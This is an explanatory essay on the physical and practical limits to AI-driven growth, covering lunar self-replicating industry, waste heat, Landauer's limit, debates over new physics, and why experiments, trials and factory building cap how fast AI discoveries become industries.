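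AI could also do the enormous amount of design work that closure requires. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, gives the example of furnace linings, which have to be baked in furnaces that already have linings. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop in detail, starting from raw soil. Ordinary methods of concentrating ore rely on water or air, and most wire insulation is plastic, which on Earth comes from oil. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), however, argues that lunar and asteroid materials together allow full closure if designers favour simple machines made from common minerals. AI could do much to settle the disagreement before any launch by producing a detailed list of processes, with the weight and output of every machine.

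A rich automated economy could also start with a much larger seed. Landing 100,000 tons instead of 100 would cost about $1.2 trillion at the prices above and save ten doublings. The seed's size matters because Binder's automated economy on Earth would also double in about a year, and a small lunar factory growing at the same rate could not catch up until growth on Earth slowed. Space industry therefore offers more room to grow rather than faster growth.

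### What experiments have shown

Engineers have begun to test the first step, extracting useful materials from lunar soil. About 40% of the soil's weight is oxygen, bound to silicon, iron, aluminium and other elements. In molten regolith electrolysis, an electric current passes through melted soil and separates the oxygen from the metals without water or carbon.

*Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a test by NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources. The team put 25 kilograms of imitation lunar soil in a vacuum chamber, heated it to about 1,400 °C over two days, and passed 210 amps through it at 45 volts. In nine hours the reactor produced 575 grams of oxygen, about 6% of what the soil contained. Releasing that much oxygen could have freed at most two kilograms of iron, and the metal ended up in slag. The current alone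 supplied about 530 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen, roughly twenty times the thermodynamic minimum. Much of this energy kept the melt hot, which a larger reactor should do more efficiently.

The space company Blue Origin has gone further with metals. It reports extracting iron, silicon and aluminium in turn from imitation soil and purifying the silicon to more than 99.999%, pure enough for solar cells (Blue Origin, 2023). Its Blue Alchemist system is meant to make complete solar cells and power cables. *From moondust to moon colonies* (Marks, 2026) reports that the company planned a 2026 demonstration of turning soil into a solar cell inside a vacuum chamber, without human intervention.

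A solar cell factory of this kind would supply much of the power for a lunar industry, but the industry would still need a way to copy its own reactors, robots and controls. Chips typically require silicon about 10,000 times purer than Blue Origin's, and equipment to pattern it. NASA's study group proposed approaching full replication in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then make those parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw soil. Engineers could attempt all these stages on Earth, where a failed bearing or furnace lining would be much easier to replace.

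## Which physical limits would bind a far more capable civilisation

Industry in space could avoid the Earth's shortages, but the laws of physics would still apply to it. Some limits are much safer to assume than others, and the table ranks four kinds from the safest to the least safe.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it would take to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws, the second law of thermodynamics and the speed of light | No ship or signal can outrun light | One of the best-tested principles in physics would have to be wrong |
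| Consequences of measured constants | Making a ton of iron from ore takes at least 6.6 gigajoules (the Gibbs floor) | Chemical bonds of a different strength |
| Limits on a known class of device or material | A solar cell with one absorbing layer converts at most about 33% of ordinary sunlight | A different kind of cell |
| Limits of present practice | Modern blast furnaces use 12.5 to 15 gigajoules per ton of iron | Better engineering or more money |

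Energy is conserved whatever a machine is made of, so we know without seeing a design that it can't create energy. The second law of thermodynamics, under which heat never flows by itself from cold to hot, is statistical, but the odds against a violation are overwhelming in anything large enough to see. The chance that 100 gas molecules are all in the left half of their box at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and a thimble of air holds more than 10¹⁹ molecules.

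The minimum energy for making iron is nearly as secure, but it applies only to iron made from ore, so miners who collected metallic iron from asteroids would avoid it. Engineers have already exceeded the efficiency limit for single-layer solar cells by stacking layers that absorb different colours. The lower of the two ceilings on superconductors' critical temperatures is also limited in scope, since it covers only conventional superconductors, while the higher one follows roughly from the constants of nature.

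### Growth and the speed of light

Even the speed of light would soon matter to an economy whose energy use kept doubling every year. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), so after 44 doublings it would be using the whole output of the Sun. Further growth would require energy from other stars, which it could reach no faster than light.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out when that growth must slow. If stars are evenly spread, the energy available to a civilisation rises with the cube of its radius X. The radius can't grow faster than the speed of light c, so the growth rate r can't exceed

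r = 3c / X

At 2% a year, a civilisation could keep growing until its radius reached about 150 light-years. If it doubled every year, the limit would be 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. A ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would take more than four years to get there, and by then demand would have grown almost 19-fold. Annual doubling would therefore have to end at about the time the civilisation was using all of the Sun's output.

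### Waste heat

On Earth, heat would become a problem much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, or 238 watts per square metre averaged over its surface. Six doublings would raise human energy use from 20 TW to 1,280 TW, just over 1% of the sunlight absorbed.

Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,280 TW of waste heat is 2.5 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the present figure at 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere. Six doublings of energy use would therefore add nearly as much heating as those gases do now.

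A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If extra heat Q joins absorbed sunlight F, the temperature rises from T₀ until the two balance again:

ΔT = T₀ × [ (1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1 ]

The table uses a starting temperature of 288 K, or 15 °C, and assumes that all the energy adds new heat.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
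|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1.1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 40 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C of warming, they expect the planet to start losing its water.

The formula understates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on a forecast for heavily industrialised regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If the climate responded to waste heat as it is expected to respond to carbon dioxide, six doublings would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2 °C.

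If energy use grew at 2% a year, as was typical of the industrial era, six doublings would take about two centuries. They would take 28 years if all energy use grew at 15% a year, the recent growth rate Nachtrieb and Smith give for AI's electricity use, and six years in an economy that doubled annually. More fuel wouldn't help, because burning it faster would heat the planet sooner, even though the deuterium in the oceans could supply fusion reactors for about 25 billion years at present energy use, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures.

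Solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. If 100 joules of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 20 of them, a panel there might reflect only 10 and turn 25 into electricity. The Earth then absorbs 10 extra joules for 25 joules of electricity, or 0.4 joules of extra heat per joule. On bright desert that reflects 35% of sunlight, the same panel would add one joule of heat per joule of electricity. A fission plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds about three joules of heat for every joule it delivers, and a fusion plant driving ordinary turbines would add about as much.

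In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfect solar panels that reflected nothing would add 0.3 joules of extra heat for every joule of electricity they generated. Electricity beamed down from space would not have this advantage, because it would come from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

A civilisation could offset some of its waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for example with mirrors in orbit. But even if it blocked all sunlight, the Earth could radiate only about 121,000 TW at its present temperature and with its present atmosphere. That would allow energy use to double between 12 and 13 times, and by then no plants could grow outdoors. More efficient machines would help, but halving the energy needed for everything would allow only one more doubling of output. Growth beyond that would have to happen away from the Earth.

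### The least energy a computation can use

Computing has a minimum energy cost as well, at least when it erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed this in 1961. A box containing a single gas molecule can serve as a one-bit memory, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit without knowing its value, a piston can push the molecule into the left half. The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, so halving the volume takes

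W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

Erasing a bit stored as the position of a single molecule in a box takes work. The molecule has the same energy afterwards, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

However a memory is designed, erasing one bit must raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least k ln 2. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by that amount, and under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall.

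In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare this minimum with real chips. An arithmetic operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, around three million times fewer. That estimate is somewhat high, since an H100 performs only about 3 × 10¹² at this precision.

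Carlsmith estimates that doing the thinking of one worker would take 10¹⁵ operations a second. A chip that performed 10¹³ operations per joule would need 100 watts to do this, and a chip at Landauer's limit would need 30 microwatts.

Conventional chips could not reach Landauer's limit. Heat can flip a stored bit by accident, and keeping the chance of that down to one in 10¹⁷ takes an energy barrier of about 40 kT. Conventional circuits dissipate that energy each time they switch, so their practical minimum is nearly 60 times Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that present chip technology has room for only about a 200-fold improvement.

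Cooling a chip on Earth doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit takes 75 times less energy at 4 K than at 300 K, but an ideal refrigerator would use exactly that difference to pump the heat into a room at 300 K. A computer in deep space could release heat at a few degrees above absolute zero without a refrigerator, but it would need enormous radiators because cold surfaces radiate so weakly.

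Reversible computing avoids the limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation could work this way. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing any bits.

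The laws of physics set no known minimum for the energy each reversible computing step must waste. However, circuits have to change state gradually to keep the losses low. In typical designs, halving the speed halves the energy lost per operation but doubles the number of chips needed for the same output. Correcting errors also uses energy, because it means erasing the record of what went wrong. Reversible computing would therefore save electricity partly by using more hardware, which would make it a poor choice for an economy short of chips.

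### Davidson's estimate of the room left for AI

Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's limit in estimating how far AI could advance before it approached physical limits. They measure progress in effective computing, which counts better software as if it were more computing power.

| Source of progress | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ | Comparison with human learning |
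| Chip technology | 10⁶ | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, using energy captured on the Earth | 10⁵ | Available sunlight and a larger share of electricity for AI |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | a further 10⁹ | The Sun's total power |

Multiplying these gives 10²⁴ with energy from the Earth and 10³³ with all the Sun's energy. A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lowered the software figure to about 10¹², which reduces both totals tenfold.

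The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and they assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10²⁹. That gap suggests room for a 100,000-fold improvement. They then multiply by between 10⁴ and 10¹² to account for how much more efficient than a brain an ideal learner might be. If developers could train a system as capable as the best humans with only 10²⁶ operations, the gap with human learning would shrink to 100-fold. No known law sets how efficient an ideal learner can be, so the software estimate belongs much lower in the ranking than Landauer's limit.

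The figure for the Earth also looks too high because of heat. It assumes that solar power could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, to about 60,000 TW. That would warm the Earth by about 10 °C even with perfect panels, according to Balbi and Lingam's formulas. To avoid this, people would have to reflect a lot of sunlight elsewhere or accept a smaller increase in energy supply. Davidson and colleagues themselves warn that diminishing returns and regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

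### When experts said something was impossible

People who doubt such limits often point to experts who wrongly declared a technology impossible. In articles published in 1901 and 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine would probably need some new metal or new force. His main reason was that a bird doubled in every dimension weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew in December 1903, about two months after the second article.

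Newcomb's geometry was correct. The larger bird has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up, so it needs about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. A better engine could supply that power, but Newcomb wrongly guessed that engines would stay too heavy and that a flying machine would have to resemble an enlarged bird. The Wrights used stacked wings and a petrol engine that produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed roughly 80 kilograms.

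The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Experimenters at his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 35 times the energy of the fastest protons used, but only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom, when about one in 35 was needed to break even.

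Rutherford was right about that method. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. In 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in 1942. Rutherford had assumed that a limit on known devices applied to all devices.

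Perpetual motion is the contrasting case. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for it in 1775, largely because of a long record of failure. About seventy years later, physicists established the conservation of energy, which explained the failures, and no machine has violated it since.

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch concludes that a sound argument for impossibility must ultimately rest on a law of nature. He uses the example of perpetual motion. An inventor who hears that a machine fails because one axle turns the wheel too weakly may spend years improving the axle, while one who understands that energy is conserved will stop. He writes that disputes over aeroplanes, nuclear power, controlled fusion and molecular assemblers have been "more about the participants' intuitions than science".

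Newcomb's and Rutherford's judgements are famous because they were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often such judgements fail. They do give us reason to distrust arguments that start from real facts but then assume a particular kind of machine, as Newcomb's did. Smalley's argument against molecular assemblers, which started from facts about atoms, did the same.

Deutsch asks for the same care from optimists, who also need a principle to support their claim if they say something is possible before anyone has designed it. Exploratory engineering partly answers this by supplying the design.

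### Deutsch's claim that knowledge is the only obstacle

Deutsch's principle is that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, if they have the right knowledge. The argument for it concerns a transformation that no law rules out but that nobody ever manages to perform. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or wealth, people could overcome it. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, its permanence would itself be a law of nature, and the transformation would be impossible after all.

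In a talk, Deutsch (2005) used intergalactic space as an extreme example. A cube of it the size of the solar system contains about a million tons of matter, mostly hydrogen. With the right knowledge, scientists could fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements, use the energy released and build a space station. Deutsch concluded that the limiting factor is "not resources but knowledge". In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch called worries about running out of resources "fundamentally flawed".

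One objection is that Deutsch's principle is empty. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, admits that it can sound like the tautology that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. The essay replies that the principle makes a substantial claim, that only the laws of physics can prevent people from gaining the knowledge they need. This is a real claim about the world, but it gives no way to tell in advance whether a particular technology is possible, or to estimate how long the knowledge would take to find.

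Quantity is a bigger problem when applying the principle to shortages. *Constructor Theory* counts a task as possible if no law limits how accurately a machine could perform it, and treats lack of wealth as a local obstacle. By this definition, making copper out of other elements is possible. Suppose a particle accelerator could do it using 100 million electronvolts per atom, which is optimistic. A kilogram would take about 150 trillion joules, around three million times the energy needed to mine it. The world's entire energy supply would make around 4,200 tons a year, while mines already produce 23 million tons.

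Deutsch has a partial answer. His principle covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", according to a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. On that reading, making 23 million tons of copper a year with today's energy supply and accelerators may be impossible. The principle then holds, but it no longer supports the conclusion that resources don't matter.

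Applying the principle also requires knowing the laws. Deutsch believes that even our best theories may be false, and Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that this undermines some of Deutsch's claims about quantum theory. This possibility also means that nobody can be certain a list of what the laws allow is final. Deutsch hopes that constructor theory, which restates physics in terms of possible and impossible transformations, will eventually provide principles for deciding such cases. In *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), identifying the parts of quantum information theory that don't depend on particular laws of motion is still an aim.

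### Carroll's claim that everyday physics is complete

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the laws governing everyday matter are completely known. Ordinary objects consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that quantum field theories of this type have a built-in range of energies and interaction strengths within which they apply. Once experimenters have tested such a theory within its range, it should stay accurate there even if a deeper theory replaces it elsewhere.

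Under quantum field theory, if an undiscovered particle could noticeably push on ordinary atoms, physicists could generally create it by smashing ordinary particles together. They have looked for such particles and found none. Any undiscovered particle should therefore interact too weakly, need too much energy to make, or decay too fast to matter in daily life. Carroll notes that the pion, discovered in 1947, is arguably the last fundamental discovery that anyone has put to practical use.

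This leaves a great deal to invent. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, Carroll compares the known laws of physics to the rules of chess, which a person can know without being a grandmaster. For example, nobody understands high-temperature superconductivity, although Carroll sees every reason to think that the known laws will explain it.

Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) objects that leading thinkers in many periods, including physicists after Newton, would have said the same. Carroll's article already contains a good answer. In 1900 the gaps in physics included everyday things, since nobody could explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Today the known gaps, such as dark matter and the Big Bang, lie far outside everyday experience.

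*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) raises a philosophical objection to the assumption that the behaviour of large things follows from that of their smallest parts. It argues that this belief grew out of experience with objects such as woven cloth and may fail at scales far smaller than atoms. Such a failure might matter a great deal for a final theory, but chemists and engineers work at scales where experiments have tested the known laws directly.

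A more practical reply is that technology can operate outside everyday conditions. Some grand unified theories, which try to combine the forces of particle physics, predict magnetic monopoles far too heavy for any accelerator to make. A few might survive from the early universe, and in some of these theories a monopole could make protons decay without being used up. A reactor built around one might release over a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen fusion. Carroll's argument does not rule out such a particle, because collision experiments would not be expected to have produced it. But physicists have searched for monopoles for decades without a confirmed detection.

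The muon, an exotic, short-lived relative of the electron, can pull hydrogen nuclei close enough together to fuse, even in a cold liquid. But it is useless as an energy source because making one takes around 5 billion electronvolts, and the roughly 150 fusions it causes before it is lost release only about 2.6 billion.

### Whether a superintelligence could rely on new physics

Carroll thinks the rules for ordinary matter are known, and Deutsch thinks people know very little of what those rules allow. These views are compatible. If both are right, a superintelligence would gain most by finding new arrangements of known particles, such as better catalysts, superconductors and molecular machines. The technologies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also rely on known physics.

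Deutsch does not expect a superintelligence to understand anything that people couldn't. He argues in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview with Carroll, that a human brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory. Speed could still make a large practical difference. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that existing hardware could support human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. At that speed, a century of thinking would take less than four days.

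A superintelligence might well discover new physics, but a new theory would have to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet engineers still use Newton's equations for most rocket flights. Similarly, a deeper theory would not change the energy needed to make iron from ore.

The known gaps in physics also offer little raw material. Dark matter outweighs ordinary matter in the universe about five to one, but a volume of space the size of the Earth contains only about half a kilogram of it.

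Testing new theories of physics could require a lot of industrial capacity. The Large Hadron Collider needs a ring 27 kilometres around to reach its present energy. With magnets of the same strength, a collider that reached a thousand times that energy would need a ring 27,000 kilometres around, about two-thirds of the Earth's circumference. A superintelligence might design more compact accelerators, or find clues in precise small experiments and existing data, but it couldn't confirm a theory by thought alone.

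## How quickly a discovery could become an industry

A discovery usually goes through four stages before it can relieve a shortage. Researchers design a device or material, test it in experiments, make small quantities in a pilot plant, and build factories to produce it in bulk. More intelligence shortens the design stage most. It helps less with running experiments and building factories, which both take time.

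*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates that future AI could speed up thinking tasks in biomedical research, such as planning experiments and analysing data, by up to 100 times, and physical laboratory work by up to 25 times. One protein-engineering project it describes took six months with automated testing, including shipping delays. The project's developers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Eight senior researchers consulted for the paper doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and running of experiments.

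### From nuclear fission to the bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, six years and seven months after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin.

The theory came quickly. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Their reasoning was sound, but they had to guess how readily fast neutrons would split uranium-235, because nobody had a pure sample to measure.

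Producing the fissile material for the atomic bomb cost far more than designing the bomb. The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and about 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons.

A pilot plant also exposed a serious mistake in the design of the plutonium bomb. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun. In 1944 the first samples from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge released so many stray neutrons that this bomb would have blown itself apart too early. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the possibility in 1943, but nobody knew how bad the problem was until the samples arrived. The laboratory had to switch to a harder design, which used explosives to crush the plutonium from all sides.

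The Manhattan Project saved time by overlapping the stages. It built at once the plants for several rival methods of separating uranium, and it began work at Hanford before the experimental reactor had run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which history runs ten times as fast, with around 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. Hanford's first reactor started up about 18 months after work on the site began, so at that speed workers would have had about eight weeks to finish it.

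### The Covid vaccines

Messenger RNA vaccines give cells instructions for making a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists in China released the genome of the Covid virus around 10 January 2020. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine within about three days, but US regulators did not authorise it until 340 days later.

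| Step in Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January | |
| First trial batch made | 7 February | 25 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 38 |
| Trial of 30,000 people begins | 27 July | 133 |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 144 |

A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days. But the design relied on about 30 years of earlier research, including ways to stop the immune system from overreacting to the RNA and to hold a similar viral protein in the right shape. Better AI might have saved much more time on that research.

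The large trial had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. They received two injections 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second, so no infection counted in a volunteer's first six weeks. The final analysis compared 185 infections among people who received a placebo with 11 among those who received the vaccine. Enrolling twice as many volunteers would have produced those infections in roughly half the time, but it would not have shortened the six-week wait.

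The vaccine makers also overlapped stages, producing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Even so, Pfizer and BioNTech, which made a similar vaccine, cut their 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because they had trouble getting raw materials. They made more than three billion doses the next year.

### Graphene since 2004

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. It is extremely strong and conducts electricity well, and carbon is cheap. In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and colleagues reported isolating graphene by peeling layers from graphite with sticky tape. By 2010 researchers in South Korea had made a sheet 30 inches across, and in 2013 the European Union began a ten-year, €1 billion research programme.

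More than twenty years after its discovery, graphene is still a niche product. Manufacturers mostly use graphene flakes to strengthen plastics, rubber and coatings, or graphene films to spread heat in electronics. Large sheets tend to wrinkle or tear when workers move them off the metal they grow on. Flakes vary in quality. In 2018, Kauling and colleagues tested material from 60 producers and found that most samples contained less than 10% graphene.

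Graphene faces a different obstacle in computer chips, once its most exciting use. A digital transistor has to switch off, but ordinary graphene keeps conducting because it lacks a band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a semiconductor cannot have. The physicist Philip Wallace calculated this in 1947. A superintelligence might have steered companies away from such uses sooner and solved many of the manufacturing problems, but graphene would still have had to compete with materials that already had factories, suppliers and customers. Superconducting wire was similarly slow to get from the laboratory to the market.

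### An AI-discovered drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. To develop it, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block and to generate molecules that might block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that getting from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

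Human trials have taken much longer. The company chose its candidate in early 2021 and first tested it for safety in healthy volunteers. It then gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The final stage, a Phase 3 trial, began in September 2026 and will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). That would be 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the search began. AI saved one and a half to three and a half years at the start. Instant discovery would have saved only another 18 months, about a seventh of the total.

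Larger trials could be shorter, up to a point. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial's main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity, expressed as a yearly rate. If patients decline steadily and most of the uncertainty comes from measurement error, then

uncertainty in the rate ∝ σ / (T√N)

where σ is the error in each measurement, T the length of the trial and N the number of patients. Halving the trial's length therefore requires four times as many patients or measurements twice as precise. A 13-week trial with the same measurements would need 5,120 patients. That is more than a fifth of the number of Americans who develop the disease each year, at the rate Ren and colleagues cite. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the supply of volunteers is limited, though AI could help to recruit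 them. A 13-week trial also couldn't show whether the benefit lasted or whether side effects appeared after six months.

### Why mathematics moves faster

Mathematicians don't have to wait for patients or samples. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard questions. OpenAI released the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

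OpenAI's proof is strong evidence that AI can solve problems that defeated the best human experts, but it is little help in predicting how quickly a factory could follow from a design. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a battery still has to be manufactured after it is designed. Benjamin Jones draws the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

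### Whether intelligence can replace trial and error

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that designing physical products will always require trial and error, because no superintelligence could simulate material objects well enough to avoid it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* partly supports this view. It notes that simulations are often crude, and that AI scientists would still need controlled experiments even if they could search huge collections of existing data.

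*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that abundant AI labour would make experiments far more productive. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Robots could run many experiments at once, and good simulations could replace some of them.

Suppose a researcher wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a new material breaks down. It could be anywhere in a range of 1,024 degrees, and each test takes a day. With one furnace, raising the temperature one degree at a time could take nearly three years, while testing the middle of the remaining range each day would take ten days. With 31 furnaces, the researcher could narrow the range to 32 degrees on the first day and find the answer on the second. With 1,023 furnaces, one day would be enough. Better choices of what to test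 and more equipment can greatly shorten the search, but it will still take at least as long as a single test.

Simulation has had a similar effect in aircraft design. Boeing tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767, developed around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 a generation later, because computer simulations had ruled out most of the others. But physical tests still mattered. In 2009, a test of the 787's structure found more stress where the wings met the body than Boeing's models had predicted, and engineers had to reinforce the joint before the first flight.

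Fukuyama is probably right that trial and error won't disappear, but that doesn't show that progress must stay slow. Much of today's trial and error results from poor predictions, too little equipment and too little time to analyse experiments properly. AI could reduce all three problems, leaving the time a well-chosen experiment takes to run as the remaining limit.

### How one slow step limits the total speed-up

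The table shows a hypothetical new battery that takes ten years to get from first design to mass production. One step, testing how the battery ages, takes a year.

| Step | Today (years) | Design 100 times faster | Experiments and building 10 times faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Laboratory experiments | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ageing test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot plant | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
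| Factory | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.04 | 1.54 |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.7 times | 6.5 times |

Making design 100 times faster doesn't even double the speed of the project. If a share s of the original time can't be shortened and everything else becomes k times faster, the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is 0.1, so the speed-up can never exceed ten, however large k becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

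Engineers can speed up battery ageing tests by running them at higher temperatures. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C of warming, so a test run 40 °C hotter might compress a year of ageing into about 23 days. This works only if the battery fails in the same way when hot, which engineers have to check.

Builders can sometimes start before long-term testing is finished. Binder's plastic solar panels should last a year, but a grid using them would need only about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, panels included. If the panels failed after three months, the grid would have generated more than eight times that energy. A fast-growing economy could therefore start building after a short test and improve the panels as it went, though it could not take the same risk with a dam or a drug.

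Jones's model allows larger speed-ups because researchers can move money to whatever is holding them back. Jones assumes that people's work accounts for two-thirds of research spending and that superintelligent AI takes over 90% of that work. The work left to people would then account for a fifteenth of the original budget. Finishing everything else instantly would make research 15 times faster, and spending the whole budget on the remaining work would make it another 15 times faster, for a total speed-up of 225 times. If AI took over only 25% of people's work, the same calculation would make research just four times faster.

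But the second factor of 15 applies only if more money can speed up the remaining work. Extra staff can process more samples, but they can't make a one-year test finish sooner. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its output within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell adds that better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work usefully at once.

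### Whether AI researchers could outrun harder problems

Discoveries also tend to become harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for their cost. By this measure, research productivity in the American economy has halved about every 13 years, so the United States has had to keep doubling its research effort to maintain the same growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the historical pace took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

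AI labour could grow much faster than that, but the problems would also get harder faster. If progress sped up tenfold, research productivity would halve about every 1.3 years instead of every 13, so effort would have to grow by about 70% a year to maintain the new pace. Even the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has research effort growing fivefold each year. If AI effort were as useful as human effort, that growth would easily make up for the decline in research productivity.

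The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that without a major breakthrough, the gain from each additional AI researcher would shrink towards zero, much as an almost unlimited supply of any one kind of worker lowers the value of each.

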